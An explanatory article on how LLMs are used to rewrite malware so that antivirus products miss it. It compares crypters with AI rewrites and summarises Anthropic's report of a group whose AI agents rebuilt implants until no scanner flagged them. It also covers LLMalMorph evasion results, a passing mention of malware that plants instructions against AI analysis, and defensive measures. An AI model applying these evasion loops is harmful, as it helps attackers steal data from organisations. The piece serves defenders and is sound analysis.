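Rewriting a malicious program could hide it from antivirus software as well as disguise its author. Kucherin predicts that attackers will rely more on AI for this. Whether it works depends on how a security product recognizes malware, and most products combine several methods.

### How security software recognizes malware

Signature detection recognizes malware by known patterns in the file. The simplest signature is a hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so products also look for passages of code or text that several versions share. Signatures are fast and rarely raise false alarms, but someone has to find and analyze the malware first.

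Heuristics are rules of thumb about suspicious code. A file may look suspicious because most of it is encrypted or because it contains functions for tampering with other programs. Many products now make this judgment with machine learning models trained on large collections of harmless and malicious files. Heuristics can catch malware that nobody has seen before, but they also flag harmless programs more often.

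Behavioural detection recognizes malware by what it does when it runs. Security software can watch programs on the customer's computer, or first run a suspicious file on an isolated machine called a sandbox. If an unfamiliar program reads passwords saved in a browser and then sends data to an unknown server, it is probably an infostealer, whatever its code looks like.

Reputation systems check how many computers have a file, how long it has existed, who signed it, and whether the servers it contacts were involved in earlier attacks.

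### What a crypter changes and what a rewrite changes

A crypter typically encrypts a malicious program and puts it inside a small wrapper. When the victim opens the file, the wrapper decrypts the program in memory and starts it. The file on disk looks new, but the decrypted program is unchanged, so a security product that scans memory can still recognize its code.

An LLM can go further, as Kucherin points out, and change the program's language, structure or way of communicating. This gives it a real advantage over a crypter, because even a memory scan may find nothing that matches known malware after a thorough rewrite.

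| Method | Effect of a crypter | Effect of a thorough rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Hides the file, but often not the program in memory | Hides both until someone analyzes the new version |
| Heuristics | May backfire, because encrypted code looks suspicious | Can remove suspicious features or add new ones |
| Behavioural detection | Little | Little if the program acts the same way, more if it communicates differently |
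| Reputation | Gives the file no history, which may itself cause a warning | The same |

Rewriting has limits because the malware still has to do its job. An infostealer has to read passwords, ransomware has to change the victim's files, and a remote access Trojan has to receive commands. A behavioural rule based on one of these actions works equally well against Python and Rust versions of the same program.

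Narrower detection rules are easier to evade. A product might recognize a particular Trojan by how it contacts its server, but Kucherin says a model can change communication methods. A rule that covers any unfamiliar program sending out browser passwords would still work after that change, but broad rules also flag more legitimate software, such as backup programs.

Behavioural detection also has weaknesses that don't depend on rewriting. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) points out that many products declare a ransomware attack only after a program has encrypted a sizeable number of files. Ransomware that used AI to pick out the few most valuable files could encrypt them before setting off an alarm.

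Rewriting seems unlikely to replace crypters soon. A crypter works on a finished program, so criminals can use one on malware they have rented or bought without its source code. Rewriting is much easier with the source code, which sellers usually keep. Every rewrite can also introduce faults, whereas a crypter leaves the program's logic unchanged. Attackers will probably use both, having a model rewrite a program and then running the result through a crypter.

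### The group that rebuilt its malware until nothing caught it

On 24 September 2026, SecurityLab published an article whose headline translates as "Kaspersky found malware? AI will rewrite it and try again". According to the article, nobody has named the antivirus product involved, so readers can't connect the case with Kaspersky, although the headline suggests that attackers were rewriting malware each time Kaspersky's product caught it.

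Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, describes the case. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-20006 and considers them Russian spies. It says its findings fit public reporting that links them to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to Russian intelligence. The attackers had two families of Windows implants, a tool for stealing browser passwords, and malware for phones.

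The attackers set up AI agents to check whether security products were detecting their malware. If a product did, the agents changed the parts that had been detected, rebuilt the malware and checked again until no product detected it. The new version then went to temporary servers, ready for use in attacks. The attackers intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

Anthropic found that the group had scouted, attacked or made plans to target more than 20 organizations, mostly government, military and defence organizations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-parts manufacturers and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity and shared its findings with the authorities and other companies.

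It is hard to say how much the rebuilding contributed to this. The group got email from at least eight organizations by tricking people into approving a login to their Microsoft accounts, which doesn't require malware on the victim's computer. In North Africa it used stolen credentials for a VPN, which lets staff connect from outside. Anthropic doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt an implant, how long a rebuild took or how long each new version stayed undetected.

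Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detection faster than defenders can update it. That qualification limits the claim, as does Anthropic's reference elsewhere to "static detections alone", meaning methods that examine a file without running it. The attackers also seem to have expected that new signatures could still catch their malware, because some of their Windows malware was designed to stop the victim's computer from receiving security updates.

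The agents also made smaller changes than Kucherin describes. Anthropic says they modified and rebuilt malware, but doesn't mention them translating an implant into another language or giving it a new architecture. Changing only what a scanner has detected is closer to what attackers have long done by hand.

ReversingLabs, which sells malware analysis, had been collecting the same group's malware before Anthropic's report came out. Within 25 days, it received five builds of one early-stage program, each with a different hash. It compared them using fuzzy hashing, which gives similar files similar hashes, and found only two variants of the underlying code. A defender relying on exact hashes would have had to block each of the five builds separately, instead of detecting the two variants by looking for similar code.

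A human programmer could also produce five builds in 25 days. ReversingLabs acknowledges that it can't tell from its data whether AI made them, and the group may have produced others that never reached the company. Still, nothing in these files suggests a program that changes beyond recognition every few hours.

Attackers can also use AI to look for flaws in security software itself. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search a major security product for flaws. The group found several that were previously unknown and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Disabling or bypassing the product could be more useful to an attacker than rewriting an implant, because it would help protect every program the attacker ran afterwards.

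### What low detection counts mean

When FunkSec announced version 1.5 of its ransomware, it included a screenshot showing that only three antivirus engines on VirusTotal had detected it. Check Point Research confirmed the number, but only for the time of upload. A newly compiled program often has few detections on its first day, whoever wrote it. The count also doesn't show that AI rewriting was responsible, or that the products that missed the ransomware would have let it encrypt a customer's files. Those products may have behavioural protection that VirusTotal's scan doesn't use.

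Arctic Wolf collected a much larger set of files with signs of AI. At the time of collection, signature-based antivirus software detected nothing in 39% of them. Arctic Wolf takes this to mean that much of the code was either new or designed to evade detection.

That may be right, but the company gives no comparable figure for new human-written scripts, which signatures also miss at first. Some of the undetected files may not be dangerous. The search rule with the most matches looked for emojis in scripts, including the simple batch files that Windows users write for routine jobs. Some of the files that Arctic Wolf examined by hand failed as soon as they started because the model had written code that relied on a component that doesn't exist, so an antivirus product's failure to detect them matters little.

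Arctic Wolf also ran some of the malware in a laboratory. Its product blocked most of the samples before they could start, and its other tools detected later activity, such as the malware scheduling itself to run again, tampering with other programs' memory and contacting its server. This supports the argument that rewriting malware doesn't hide what it does. But the company was testing products it sells, on samples it had chosen from 92 scripts, and it gives no exact success rate.

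### Experiments with rewritten malware

Researchers have been trying to evade malware detection with AI rewriting since the early days of LLMs. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) summarizes a study in which GPT-3 produced 4,820 working variants of malware, some of which evaded most antivirus engines. In another study, GPT-3.5 produced 400 variants from four types of malware, and the researchers tested 160 of them against six antivirus products. Results varied widely between products. Ransomware was more likely to be caught through its behaviour, probably because it has to change many files.

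In *LLMalMorph* (2025), researchers had a freely downloadable model rewrite parts of the source code of ten Windows malware programs, producing 618 variants. For 449 of them (73%), a smaller share of VirusTotal's engines flagged the variant than flagged the original.

The table gives results for seven of the ten programs. The last column shows how many of the variants with a lower detection rate still behaved like the original.

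| Program | Engines flagging the original | Average for rewritten versions | Less-detected versions that kept their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector, a virus | 72% | 41% | 75% |
| RansomWar, ransomware | 66% | 50% | 56% |
| HiddenVNC, a remote-control program | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Dexter, a payment-terminal Trojan | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Fungus, general criminal malware | 74% | 63% | 31% |
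| Babuk, ransomware | 72% | 70% | 30% |
| Conti, ransomware | 65% | 64% | 20% |

Exeinfector, which improved most at evading detection, has only 230 lines of code. For the other six programs, about half of the engines or more still flagged the average rewritten version. Conti, the longest program in the experiment at about 8,000 lines, hardly improved, and four out of five of its less-detected versions no longer behaved like the original. An attacker needs a version that both escapes detection and works, and few versions of the larger programs did both.

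The behaviour test may have been too strict, because the researchers compared the order in which each program called Windows functions, and a rewritten program can do the same job with different calls. But a researcher had to repair variants that wouldn't compile, so the model didn't produce every working variant on its own. The model also changed individual functions within the same programming language, a much smaller change than the complete rewrite Kucherin has in mind.

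The paper reports that rewritten malware evaded a machine-learning detector up to 91% of the time. The researchers tried three such detectors, but two had missed all ten original programs, and the third had recognized only four. The 91% is the best result, for one of those four programs and one of six kinds of rewriting. In 15 of the 24 combinations of program and rewriting method, no variant got past the detector.

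*LLMalMorph* also has the most direct evidence on whether LLMs add much to existing tools. It compares its LLM-generated variants with those from Malguise, which alters compiled programs without an LLM. For three of four programs, the LLM's variants had lower detection rates on VirusTotal, by about four percentage points on average. For the fourth, Malguise did slightly better. The researchers call the improvement marginal. The comparison is also rough, because Malguise produced only one variant of each program. Malguise isn't a crypter, but the result gives little reason to think LLM rewriting has made older methods obsolete.

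All of these results came from a model with 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), which was small even in 2025. Current models are much better at editing large programs, so they would probably break fewer of them. The share of working variants is therefore the result most likely to be out of date. Attackers don't need a large commercial model for simpler code either. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, given some extra training, could produce close equivalents of real malicious scripts on consumer hardware.

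It is still unclear how well a detector recovers after retraining on rewritten malware. Arctic Wolf says, plausibly, that retraining can make machine-learning products more resilient to new variants, but it gives no detection rates from before and after. The nearest evidence comes from Orel and colleagues, whose detectors of AI authorship did well on disguised code after training on similar examples. But malware authors can test their next version against the retrained detector, so one successful round of retraining wouldn't show that the detector will keep working.

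### How defenders can respond

Faster signature updates help, but only up to a point. In this invented example, attackers start work on a new version as soon as a signature detects the old one, and every new version evades signatures until the next update. The table shows the share of the time that attackers have a version that signatures don't detect.

| Time until the signature reaches customers | Attackers need two days to rebuild | Attackers need one hour |
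|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 11% | 86% |
| One hour | 2% | 50% |
| Ten minutes | 0.3% | 14% |

When rebuilding takes two days, even slow updates leave attackers without a usable version most of the time. If AI cuts rebuilding to an hour, the security company has to deliver updates in about seven minutes to bring the share of time attackers have a usable version back to the original 11%. Attackers who keep a stock of unused versions ready would have one even more of the time. A behavioural rule that recognizes every version doesn't need updating after each rewrite, so rewriting makes such rules more valuable.

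#### Using AI to analyze malware

Defenders can also have AI write those rules. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that runs a file in a sandbox and applies LLM-written rules to the resulting report of its behaviour. If the rules don't give a clear answer, an LLM also assesses the report. Some of the rules flagged many harmless files, so the researchers discarded any that flagged a harmless program in their training data.

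Malware that does nothing malicious in a sandbox would defeat such a system. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) addresses this problem by having an LLM analyse the malware's sandbox activity and write rules to bypass the malware's checks. The system reruns the file and refines the rules until more of the malware's behaviour appears.

However, an LLM is not necessarily a good detector. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) compared a GPT model with three conventional machine-learning detectors on Android apps. The conventional detectors caught about 97% of the malware and wrongly flagged 2% to 3.4% of the harmless apps. The GPT model caught 80% and wrongly flagged 17%, which would overwhelm most security teams. When it could look up relevant reference material, it did about as well as the others.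 Malware authors are also trying to obstruct automated AI analysis, as Fetterman describes in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026).

#### Watching for traffic to AI services

Malware that calls an LLM while it runs may be detectable from those calls. Decipher's *Google* (2025) describes one example, PROMPTFLUX, as still unfinished but designed to regularly ask Gemini for new code that would evade antivirus software. A server that stores company records has little reason to contact Gemini, so such a connection is worth investigating. If the malware uses a stolen or purchased access key, the AI company can also cancel the key.

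On an office computer, the same traffic might not indicate malware, because employees use AI services all day. Check Point Research showed that malware could exploit this by exchanging messages with its operators through the public web pages of Grok and Microsoft Copilot, without an account or key that could be cancelled. It reported the problem to Microsoft and to xAI, which makes Grok. Watching for this traffic also misses malware that uses a model on the attackers' own server, and AI-written malware that never contacts a model.

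### What an organization should do differently

An organization under attack rarely needs to know whether AI wrote the malware, because its first tasks are the same either way. It has to disconnect the affected machines, find out what the attackers reached and change any stolen passwords.

If attackers can easily produce new versions of malware, an organization should be less confident that an unfamiliar file is safe just because no antivirus engine recognizes it. Lists of known malicious hashes would also go out of date sooner. These lists are still worth using because many criminals continue to send out old files, but after finding one malicious program, an organization should search its other machines for the same behaviour and server addresses as well as the same hash.

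An organization should also investigate when a computer stops receiving security updates. This was already good practice, but GTG-20006's malware makes it more urgent. When choosing a security product, it makes sense to ask how well it does against malware it has no signature for, preferably in a test the seller didn't run.

Most office workers never need to run PowerShell or Python scripts, and blocking those scripts on their computers stops human-written and AI-written loaders equally well. Backups that an intruder can't reach limit the damage from any ransomware. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, describes a criminal who used AI to help run their servers and had a list of 814 accessible installations of a file-sharing program, most of which still had the default password. The criminal used such installations to mine cryptocurrency. Changing the default passwords would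 have kept the criminal out of most of those machines, however often they rewrote their code.
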